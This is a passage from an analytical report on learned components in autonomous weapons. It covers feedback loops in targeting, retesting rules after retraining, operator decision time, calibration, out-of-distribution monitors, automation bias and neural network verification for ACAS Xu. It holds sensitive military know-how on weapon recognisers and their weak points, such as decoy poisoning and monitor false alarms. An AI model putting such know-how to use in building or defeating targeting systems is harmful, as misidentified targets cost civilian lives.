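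*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) works out how far such a loop can go when software sends patrols to places where police have previously recorded crime. The paper models the software as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Every day the software draws a ball at random and sends a patrol to the matching district. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the patrol discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too.

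In a simple model, two districts start with 10 balls each. A ball drawn at random decides which district the next patrol visits, and each crime discovered adds a ball for that district. Patrols discover a crime on 20 percent of visits to district A and 10 percent of visits to district B, so a fair division would send two-thirds of the patrols to A. At first, the patrols are divided equally and A gains balls twice as fast as B. But A then has more balls, so it gets more patrols, which discover more crime there. On average, by the time B has 20 balls, A has about 40, which is the fair share. A's share keeps growing after that, and when B has 100 balls, A has about 1,000 and receives 91 percent of the patrols. In the long run A receives practically all of them, although crime in B has never fallen. If the two districts had equal crime rates, luck in the early draws would decide how the patrols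 ended up divided.

Ensign and colleagues also found a way to correct the loop, by counting discoveries less often in places that patrols visit more. If A receives 80 percent of the patrols, the software keeps 20 percent of the discoveries from A and 80 percent of those from B. Out of 100 patrols, the 80 in A discover 16 crimes, of which the software keeps 3.2 on average. The 20 in B discover 2, of which it keeps 1.6. The ratio is two to one, which matches the ratio of crimes discovered per patrol. Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop but do not remove it.

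The closest military equivalent is software that chooses where munitions search. If it learns only from targets that munitions have found, it could keep sending them to the same valley. Developers can apply the same correction by giving less weight to finds from heavily searched areas, and can use reports from troops on the ground in place of residents' reports. The analogy is looser for a recogniser's labels, where the problem is which objects get checked and whether analysts identify them correctly. A force could counter this by having people examine a random sample of the objects its weapons ignored.

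War also differs from the urn because the opponent reacts. Tank crews who are losing vehicles in one valley will leave it, and software that counts empty searches as well as finds will then search elsewhere. In this case the opponent's reaction counteracts the runaway loop.

A weapon's detection rate can fall even if nobody changes tactics, because the weapon destroys the targets it recognizes best. Suppose an opponent has 100 tanks, half of them fitted with cages against drones. Each week the weapon detects and destroys 80 percent of the tanks without cages and 20 percent of those with them. In the first week it detects 50 percent of all the tanks, leaving 10 uncaged and 40 caged. In the second week it detects 8 of the 10 and 8 of the 40, or 32 percent of the total, although its model has not changed.

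This is a reason to retrain quickly, but doing so also gives the opponent a chance to corrupt the training data. If analysts fail to recognise decoys that attract attacks, the decoys could enter the training set labelled as tanks. A long delay between strikes and retraining gives people more time to notice the error.

### What the rules require after a change

The main U.S. rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The requirements described here are from the January 2023 version.

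Under that version, any change to a weapon after its initial operational testing requires appropriate further testing to ensure that critical safety features have not got worse. This applies both to autonomous weapons and to those that attack only targets selected by an operator. Testers must find and test each new "operating state", meaning new values of the variables that describe the system's status. A change in how the system can move between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

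These categories suit written control logic better than trained networks. A munition may have states such as searching, tracking and attacking, and move from tracking to attacking when its recogniser's score exceeds 0.9. Retraining the recogniser can change which vehicles trigger an attack without adding a state or a new route between states, so a tester who looked only for new states could miss the most important effect of the update. The general duty to show that safety has not worsened would still apply, as would a separate requirement to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

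Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ", so that it falls outside what the officials approved. The directive gives no figure for "substantially". Retraining can change every weight without changing the network's design or training procedure, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether the algorithm has changed. Some defensive weapons that an operator supervises, such as those protecting bases and crewed ships, are exempt from senior approval but are still subject to retesting.

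The U.S. Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior approval in cases of urgent military need. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* concerns notification of waivers and adds provisions on legal reviews for lethal autonomous weapons.

The directive also requires developers to demonstrate, before fielding, that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A fast correction is valuable if a weapon has started to mistake buses for tanks, but a team that issues one within days is unlikely to have time for thousands of live trials. Suspending use of the weapon until testing is finished would avoid this conflict between speed and testing, but commanders may not accept going without it in wartime.

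Testing capacity may shrink just as updates become more frequent. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds. A Senate committee's bill would make that office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The bill would also write the existing review process into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. The repository could help developers notice that an update had caused harm. When Liang wrote, in summer 2026, it was uncertain whether Congress would pass these provisions.

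The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) requires a new ethical risk assessment when material changes to a project's scope or outputs suggest that its overall risk has changed. If the context of use changes, the people responsible must re-examine how humans exercise control. They must also demonstrate performance with confidence that matches the danger of failure, and consider whether the targets set for an older method are still acceptable for the AI that replaces it. One of the policy's ethical principles covers harms that arise as systems "learn, change or are redeployed". According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the ministry's guidance for industry treats assurance as a continuing cycle rather than a single test.

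Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties, including Britain, to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It does not specify how large a change makes a weapon new. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its directive requires legal reviews of modifications as well as new purchases. A lawyer reviewing a retrained model faces much the same difficulty as a tester, because the evidence the review relies on may describe how the previous version behaved.

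Government experts have also drafted a text under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes it as covering human control before and during deployment, but objects that once a drone is jammed, only the choices made before launch still have any effect. Retraining can change what those choices do. An operator who permits attacks on "tanks" is permitting attacks on whatever the installed model classifies as tanks, so control before launch depends on knowing which version is installed and how it behaves.

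The convention's review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they left open whether future measures will be legally binding.

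## Whether operators can diagnose a network failure in time

An operator watching a munition's video may be the last person who can stop it from attacking a mislabelled vehicle. There is reason to doubt that people can do this in a system accident, in which Perrow, as quoted in *Book Review*, described the interactions as "incomprehensible for some critical period of time". *Book Review* adds that operators who intervene in a tightly coupled system may make things worse because they have misunderstood the problem. The confusion at Three Mile Island lasted about two hours, whereas a munition's operator usually has seconds to act.

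### What the operator has to work out

Suppose the screen shows a box labelled "tank" with a score of 0.93, but the vehicle in the box is a truck. The operator has to notice the error, find its cause and choose a response. Several causes could produce the same wrong label, and each needs a different remedy.

| Possible cause | What else the operator might notice | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, absent from the training images | Odd labels all over the scene | Stop relying on the recogniser for this flight |
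| Dirt on the lens | The same blurred patch in every frame | Use another sensor or drone |
| A type of truck absent from the training images | Nothing, because the other labels are right | Reject this target |
| A software update that raised all the scores | More targets than usual | Go back to the old version before the next launch |

If the munition can safely break off its attack, the operator only has to notice the error. An operator who sees a truck labelled "tank" can cancel the attack and investigate the cause later. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such option, because adding water and holding it back both seemed dangerous. A ship's crew that doubts a "missile" label has no safe choice either, because firing could destroy an airliner and holding fire could let a missile hit the ship.

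An operator needs time even to notice a failure. Suppose the munition begins its dive 600 metres from the truck at 50 metres a second, and so will hit in 12 seconds. It needs 3 seconds to pull away, and delays in the video and the radio command take another second. That leaves the operator 8 seconds to look at the vehicle, doubt the label and cancel, whereas the analyst who spotted the shepherd in the Maven video needed 40 seconds.

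Designers can give operators more time by asking for the decision before the dive. One more circle with a radius of 200 metres takes about 25 seconds at the same speed. The extra time loosens the coupling in Perrow's sense, although the target may drive away. A ship's crew cannot add time in this way. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds.

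### Weapons with no link after launch

Some weapons have no link to an operator in flight, and jamming can cut the link to others. The Russian drone that killed three people in July 2026 had no link. Nobody can diagnose a fault in such a weapon while it is flying. Software on board may still detect that something is wrong, but the designers must choose the response in advance, such as holding fire. If the weapon holds fire whenever the software flags a problem, and the software wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar vehicles, the weapon will not fire at 5 percent of its real targets, and commanders may want to disable the check.

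Without a video link, the crew also learns nothing that could help with the next launch. Suppose a crew plans to launch ten munitions, an hour apart, on the first snowy day of winter. It might launch all ten, even if a link might have shown the first one choosing a bus as its target and led the crew to cancel the rest. One precaution would be to first fly a reusable drone with the same network and a working link over the area, and compare its labels with what people can see.

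### Confidence scores and calibration

The simplest aid to an operator is the confidence score, but the score has to be calibrated. Among labels that score 0.8, about 80 percent should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort a network's labels into groups by score and calculate

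ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

where n is the total number of labels, nₘ is the number in group m, accₘ is the share of that group that is right, and confₘ is the group's average score. Here is an example with 1,000 labels.

| Labels in group | Average score | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
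| 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The error is 0.07, so the scores are 7 percentage points too high on average. If the Air Force's experimental recogniser gave every label a score of 0.90 and was right 25 percent of the time, its error was 0.65.

Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old 5-layer one but much more overconfident. Part of their explanation is that training keeps rewarding higher scores after the network labels all its training examples correctly. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the numbers that enter the softmax formula by a constant, which engineers choose using held-out data. In the earlier example, dividing the numbers 2, 5 and 1 by 2 lowers the score for "truck" from 0.94 to 0.74. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, temperature scaling does not affect accuracy, because the same label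 still has the highest score.

However, the farm tractor's score in that example also drops from 0.94 to 0.74, so the operator still cannot tell it from a real truck. Guo and colleagues assumed that the inputs in use would resemble the calibration data. According to research summarised in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), calibration deteriorates when the data shift, even if accuracy is partly maintained. The paper also reports that larger models with more pre-training tend to be better calibrated on unfamiliar data, whereas Guo and colleagues had found that larger networks were worse calibrated. In radar recognition, Zhou and colleagues still listed getting models to detect their own limits as future work.

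A classifier can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in some places. Suppose it gives 900 labels a score of 0.9, 800 for vehicles on roads and 100 for vehicles near farms. If 760 of the road labels and 50 of the farm labels are right, then 810 of the 900 are right, which is perfect calibration overall. But near farms, labels with a score of 0.9 are right only half the time.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

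Developers can add a monitor that raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. The easiest kind flags any label with a low confidence score. *CORE* (2026) notes that this method misses unfamiliar inputs that get confident scores. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 image networks and found that score-based monitors set to accept 95 percent of familiar images also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average. These monitors can also flag familiar images that are ambiguous. A picture of a tank beside a truck may get a low score for either label, even though the network has trained on plenty of both.

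Another kind of monitor measures distance in feature space. A network's next-to-last layer represents each image as a list of numbers, called features, which tend to be similar for images of the same class. The monitor calculates how far a new image's features are from the average for each class, relative to how much that class normally varies. A difference of 2 on one feature is ordinary if tanks usually vary by 2 on it, but suspicious if they vary by 0.5. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) uses this method to identify drones by their radio signals. It sets each class's limit at the average distance plus three standard deviations. If signals from one drone model are on average 10 away from the class average, with a standard deviation of 2, the limit is 16. A new signal that is closer to that class than to any other, but 19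 away from it, counts as unknown.

Müller and Hein (2025) improved this measure in *Mahalanobis++*. They noticed that some images, such as a plain black one, can produce small feature values throughout, which may place them misleadingly close to familiar classes. Scaling each image's feature values to the same overall magnitude largely solved the problem. One network's monitor failed 10 of 17 tests with simple artificial images before the change and none after it. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the improved monitor missed an average of 34.9 percent of unfamiliar images across 44 networks and five collections of photographs, compared with 52.7 percent for a monitor based on confidence scores.

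A distance monitor fails when the network never learned the features that distinguish a new object from the classes it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the distance monitor did barely better than chance. Similarly, a network can learn to separate tanks from trucks without learning what distinguishes a truck from a tractor.

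The remaining common method is to train several networks and flag inputs on which they disagree. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that such networks often disagree more where training data were sparse, but advises treating disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty, not a complete measure of abnormality. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns engineering simulations, warns that networks that learned similar solutions can agree closely on a wrong answer. This is likely in weapons, because networks trained on the same data share many errors. Li and colleagues found that as a model trained on more examples of familiar inputs, its uncertainty became less useful for identifying unfamiliar ones. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that groups of networks used as detectors for road scenes were poorly calibrated even in familiar conditions, and were also less accurate.

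Adding a class for "other" helps only if its training examples resemble the inputs that turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly classed bottles and cans as "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. By the same logic, a recogniser trained with sheds and buses as "other" might reject a caravan but still accept a tractor.

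For radar, Shaya proposes a check that does not depend on the network. The weapon's software has the viewing angle of each image, so it can calculate the gap to the nearest training angle for each type of vehicle and refer the image to an analyst when the gap is large. In Shaya's experiment with incomplete libraries, the share of images of missing vehicles that the network labelled as one of the well-covered types rose from 26 percent at a gap of 15 degrees to 69 percent at 30 degrees. The check would catch many such errors, but it would not flag a tank with a metal cage seen from a familiar angle.

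All these monitors need a box or score to check. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that a detector may ignore an unknown object instead of mislabelling it, and then it produces neither. Detectors can also miss familiar objects. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), the best detector missed over 40 percent of drones. Misses were especially common when the drone was very small, buildings cluttered the background, or the drone was about as warm as its surroundings. An operator who looked only at the detector's boxes would have no reason to suspect a problem.

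### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a recogniser examines 10,000 objects and 1 percent of them are unfamiliar. A monitor catches 95 percent of the unfamiliar objects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the familiar ones. It raises 95 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16 percent of its alarms are real. The table compares this monitor with the averages that Müller and Hein measured on photographs.

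| Monitor | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95 percent | 95 | 495 | 16 percent |
| Confidence score, average of 44 networks | 47 | 495 | 9 percent |
| Improved distance, average of 44 networks | 65 | 495 | 12 percent |
| Improved distance, best of the 44 networks | 82 | 495 | 14 percent |

Detecting more of the unfamiliar objects would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because familiar objects are 99 times as common. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more. If the first monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent and still caught 95 percent of the unfamiliar objects, 66 percent of its alarms would be real. In practice, a stricter threshold would also catch fewer unfamiliar objects.

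An operator who has checked a dozen alarms and found ten of them false may start to ignore new ones. But the share of alarms that are real depends on where the weapon is. If the weapon flies into a region where half the objects are unfamiliar, 95 percent of the same monitor's alarms are real, and the operator has no direct way of knowing that the proportion has changed.

Twenty objects produce about one alarm on average in the familiar region and about ten in the new region. A crew that counted alarms could therefore recognise within a few minutes that conditions had changed, even if it could not judge any single alarm in 8 seconds. This makes monitors more useful for deciding whether to rely on a recogniser at all than for correcting a single engagement.

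Even a real alarm does not mean that the label is wrong. In Shaya's tests, networks still labeled more than half of the images correctly at a gap of 15 degrees. An operator who rejected every such image would discard more correct labels than wrong ones.

### Visual explanations

A heat map is meant to explain a network's label by colouring the parts of the image that influenced it most. If the label is "tank" and the brightest colours lie on churned mud, the operator might suspect a mistake.

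Shaya cites a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing that used heat maps to examine a network that classifies military vehicles in radar images. The network was 97.6 percent accurate, but the maps indicated that it relied on the surrounding ground for six of the ten vehicle types. This finding is valuable to a developer, who has time to retrain the network. The maps would be a poor warning for an operator, because a network that relies on the ground for most vehicle types and is nearly always right will produce many suspicious maps beside correct labels. A wrong label can also come with a normal map. A network may label a tractor as a truck because of the tractor's wheels, and the map would then be centred on the vehicle, as expected.

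Research on whether explanations help people catch errors is also discouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) draws on a 2025 review of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy deserves. The review found that simplistic explanations and mentally demanding ones can both increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs encourage users to question and check the output, but an operator with 8 seconds can do little checking. The review covers work with AI in general, so results could differ for trained operators reading infrared or radar images.

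### How people respond to AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people change their minds when a machine disagrees. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with some features hidden and either 7 or 10 seconds for each.

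In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. It randomized whether the advice was right. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least AI background, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Participants who got every practice aircraft right switched on an AI's advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

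These rates include both good and bad changes. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often reasonable.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer from the picture, the cadets switched to the AI's advice about 8 percent of the time when it was wrong, compared with about 18 percent for the survey group. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52 percent for the survey group. The difference in switching remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this and for AI background, but the study cannot establish that military training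 was the reason.

The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference among the public. Trusting a well-tested system more is usually right, but it could mislead them under distribution shift, because the tests took place in conditions that no longer apply.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The 516 rounds counted for the cadets make up nearly all of the easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so the figure seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

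Neither experiment gave participants a confidence score for each aircraft, a heat map or an alarm, so neither shows whether those aids would have helped. Kahn and colleagues also could not test whether people notice something the software has missed entirely, as an operator would have to if the detector overlooked a drone.

### Crews and rule-based software

Crews have had the same trouble with conventional software. According to Horowitz and Kahn, errors in the Patriot's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, and crews habitually left the system on its automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Engineers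 could have read the rules in both systems line by line, but this didn't help crews who had only moments to decide.

Errors in rules are easier to spot during an engagement because rules use measurements that people understand. If the screen shows "tank, length 7.1 metres" beside a vehicle that is obviously as long as a bus, the operator can see that something is wrong. Developers can display the same measurement next to a network's label. This would expose some errors but would not explain the label, because the network may not have used length.

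Human sources can also agree and be wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were approaching, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos, who led the platoon, authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two American soldiers. No AI was involved, but Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome. He opposes letting a machine make the decision.

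### Investigation afterwards

After an engagement, investigators have time to run tests that the operator could not. Suppose they have the frame in which the recogniser labelled the truck a tank, and a copy of the installed network. They run the network on the frame and get the same tank score, 0.93, which suggests that the computer was working normally. A different score would point to a memory fault or the wrong software version. Next they replace the snow around the truck with bare soil, and the score falls to 0.30. Then they run the previous version of the network on the original frame and get 0.25. They now know that the latest update made the recogniser sensitive to snow, and they can search other flights for trucks mislabelled in the same way.

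In rule-based software, investigators could find the faulty line of code. With a network, they may have to examine the training images and retrain it several times to learn why the update had this effect. If the detector steers the camera, they also cannot use replay to see what the camera would have recorded if the label had been correct.

Diagnosis depends on what data the weapon saved. An infrared camera that produces 640 by 512 pixels thirty times a second, at two bytes per pixel, generates about 20 megabytes a second, or 24 gigabytes in a 20-minute flight. That fits on a memory card, but the card may not survive the impact. Sending it all by radio would require about 160 megabits a second. Compressed video needs far less bandwidth, but compression changes the pixels, so the network may give a different score when investigators replay the video.

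A compromise that requires less data is to transmit a log of the labels, scores, tracks, software version and operator's commands, along with a few uncompressed frames from the moment of decision. Ten frames total less than 7 megabytes. A recording of the operator's screen would also help, because without it investigators cannot tell whether the operator missed a warning or never received one.

Investigating a failure quickly can also help the next operator. If crews learn within a day that the recogniser mistakes trucks for tanks in snow, they can spot that error much faster than they could diagnose a new one. The warning remains reliable until developers replace the network.

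## Whether learned components make weapon software simpler

Written rules can also interact in unplanned ways. Suppose a recogniser has one rule that labels any hot object 6 to 8 metres long as a tank, and another that labels anything with a cargo bed as a truck. A hot 7-metre truck satisfies both. A programmer resolves the conflict by adding a third rule that the cargo-bed rule overrides the heat rule, and the recogniser then labels a tank with crates on its rear deck as a truck. A thousand rules form 499,500 pairs that might conflict, and nobody can test them all in every kind of weather. Most of the interactions behind the Uber crash involved rules that had each seemed sensible alone.

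The case for learned components is that one network can replace the whole collection of rules, including the exceptions and the order of priority. An ordinary network does the same number of multiplications and additions on every input, so engineers know in advance how much computing it needs. A network can also replace several modules, which removes the interfaces between them and any hidden assumptions about the data they exchange.

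### From a lookup table to 45 small networks

The best-documented example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has to turn measurements into steering instructions quickly, as a weapon's guidance does, though it is not a weapon. Once a second it chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Its designers described each situation by seven quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each, and calculated a table of scores for the five advisories. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Shrinking it by a factor of 180 left 120 million situations, which still took up more than 2 gigabytes. Existing certified aircraft computers required a version smaller than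 about 120 megabytes.

Julian and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 weights to reproduce the scores. It took up 2.4 megabytes and chose a different advisory from the table in 2 percent of situations. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, it had 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.55 for the table. But it took 50 times as long to compute, so the researchers split the job among 45 smaller networks and ran only one at a time. That version was 3 percent faster than the table.

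This is good evidence that a network can be compact and work well, but weaker evidence about conflicting rules, because the table came from mathematical optimisation rather than from programmers adding exceptions.

### What Reluplex proved

Researchers can also prove properties of small networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each and together need less than 3 megabytes of memory. Each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative.

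A network with one neuron illustrates the method. The input x lies between 0 and 1, the neuron computes max(0, 2x − 1), and the output is 3 minus the result. An engineer wants to prove that the output never falls below 2. If x is at most 0.5, the neuron gives 0 and the output is 3. If x is larger, the output is 4 − 2x, which is at least 2 because x cannot exceed 1. These two cases cover every possible input, so the proof holds even for inputs that nobody has tested.

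A network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Their program, Reluplex, splits a neuron into two cases only when simpler adjustments fail, so it skips most of the combinations.

The tests covered ten properties. Two required that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested. It also proved that one network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. It proved a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 of 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four.

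Two properties failed. The first, that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst choice when the other aircraft was distant and slow, failed on 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues accepted this because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. The second failure was a real error. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should have advised either "weak left" or "clear of conflict", but Reluplex found an input for which the network advised something else. The lookup table did not have this fault, and they expected retraining to remove it from the network.

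### What verification can handle now

Verification has since become much faster. Researchers compare their programs in an annual contest, which had 8 teams and 16 main sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 13 programs and 24 main sets in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, including the one property on which Reluplex had reached no result.

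The table shows how the best programs did on four of the sets. A problem counts as solved if the program either proved the property or found a valid counterexample.

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
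| Classifiers of small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of inputs seems to matter as well as the number of weights, although the comparison is rough because the people who proposed the photograph problems had removed the easiest ones. The largest network in the contest was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs, but its inclusion does not show that any program verified it. The contest's object detector was a cut-down version of YOLO that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, while the infrared camera described earlier produces images of 640 by 512.

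The properties that can be proved also differ. For ACAS Xu, engineers can state a requirement in terms of distance and angle and prove it for a whole region of the sky. For an image classifier, a typical property is that one photograph keeps its label if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 1/255 of its range. A proof of this property covers faint adversarial changes to that photograph, but not snow or a new viewing angle. Nobody can write a formula that separates all images of tanks from all other images, so nobody can prove that a recogniser always labels tanks correctly. Proof therefore suits a small controller with a few measured inputs much better than it suits recognition.

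Training a classifier to be easier to verify can make it less accurate. One of the contest's networks, trained to resist brightness changes of 2/255, classified 84 percent of its test photographs correctly, and a verifier could guarantee the result for 66 percent. When trained for changes of 8/255, the same design classified 57 percent correctly, and a verifier could guarantee the result for 35 percent.

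The verifiers are themselves complicated programs with faults. One that finished fourth gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

### The same table without a network

A learned component may be unnecessary even where it works. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compressed the system's tables without a learned component. A binary decision diagram is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, in which branches that lead to the same answers are merged. The five diagrams need 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes each, compared with 944 for each table, and they always give the same advisory as the table.

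Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the 45 small networks with the tables. The networks matched 92 to 99 percent of the "clear of conflict" advisories but only 57 to 70 percent of the turn advisories. An overall average can obscure this gap. If 90 percent of situations need no turn, a network that matches 98 percent of those and 60 percent of the rest matches 94 percent overall.

A mismatch may be harmless, since a network might advise a strong turn where the table advises a weak one. Julian and colleagues had found that their single large network preserved 90 to 94 percent of turns, and in simulation the final version of their small networks led to slightly fewer near-collisions than the table. Engineers can also keep parts of the table for situations where the networks are unreliable, but this raises the storage for each table to at least 65 megabytes and cancels much of the saving.

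Even if a network does a fixed number of calculations, its running time can vary because it also depends on memory access and on whatever else the computer is doing. On four small onboard computers, the networks took 72 to 514 microseconds on average, while a diagram took 3 to 7. Individual network runs on the slowest computer ranged from about 1 microsecond to 16 milliseconds.

The diagrams store only the chosen advisory, not the scores, so unlike the networks they cannot be used to weigh several approaching aircraft against one another. More importantly for weapons, a diagram is made by compressing an existing table of answers. Nobody could work out the correct label for every possible infrared image, so this alternative exists for some control tasks but not for recognition.

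Boniol and colleagues then checked the ten properties from the Reluplex work on the original tables. The "weak left" property held, so the network's error on that property came from the compression. Four other properties failed on two or three of the five tables. One of these was the rule about turning strongly right, which Reluplex had proved for a single network. A verifier cannot determine whether the tables or the properties are wrong, so engineers must decide.

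### Where the complexity goes

Replacing the ACAS Xu lookup table with neural networks made the software on board the aircraft simpler but harder to develop. Engineers tune the system with hand-set penalties, one of which discourages it from ending a strong turn too early. With the table, this penalty enlarged the area in which the system advised strong turns, but Julian and colleagues found that it had much less effect on the networks.

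Their own training method caused this, because it weighted some errors more heavily than others to keep the best advisory ahead, which widened the gaps between scores. Suppose the table scores "clear of conflict" at 11 and "strong left" at 10, where higher is better. A penalty of 2 on "clear of conflict" lowers it to 9 and puts "strong left" ahead. If the network has learned scores of 14 and 10, the same penalty leaves "clear of conflict" ahead, at 12.

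The team fixed this by including the penalties in training. A separate penalty made the scores jump abruptly, so the team removed it from the training data and added it back afterwards with a formula. In a new set of 10 million simulated encounters, the first version of the small networks had 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, an updated table had 1.47, and the networks with both repairs had 1.45. The repaired networks still reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did. An engineer who wants to change a penalty may now have to retrain the networks, rather than just change a number as before.

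In a recogniser, conflicts between rules can turn into conflicts between training examples. Suppose one team of labellers marks armoured engineering vehicles as tanks and another marks them as trucks, in equal numbers. Anyone reading the code could see two contradictory rules, but training on contradictory labels produces no error message, only scores near 0.5 for those vehicles. The developers have to find the problem by auditing the labels or testing on that type of vehicle. They also have to do more testing overall, because every retrained version needs new test evidence.

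### Checks lost between the stages

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) use Perrow's theory to argue against merging processing stages. Early translation software identified parts of speech, then looked up words, then formed sentences. Each step needed sanity checks, which could stop an error from spreading to the next. A modern network translates in a single step, without these checks.

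The same could happen in a munition. A network that turns pixels directly into fin commands doesn't output an estimate of the target's length, so designers could not add the check described earlier, which rejects any "tank" longer than 8 metres. They could train the network to estimate length as well, but the fin commands might not depend on that estimate.

Bianchi and colleagues argue from experience and do not measure how many errors the old checks caught. They also warn that in a chain of separate models, one model's errors pass to the next. Shortening the chain would reduce that problem and leave fewer intermediate outputs for undeclared consumers to rely on. They call AI complex partly because the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. But complexity in Perrow's sense depends on how parts interact, and a decision diagram with over a million lines of generated code can be entirely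 predictable.

Merging the stages into a single network therefore helps if, in a given weapon, mismatches between stages do more harm than the errors that a check between stages would have caught. Fixed, well-tested interfaces are a reason to keep the stages separate. If developers update each stage often and cannot retest the whole chain, a single network may be safer.

### The two chains indicator by indicator

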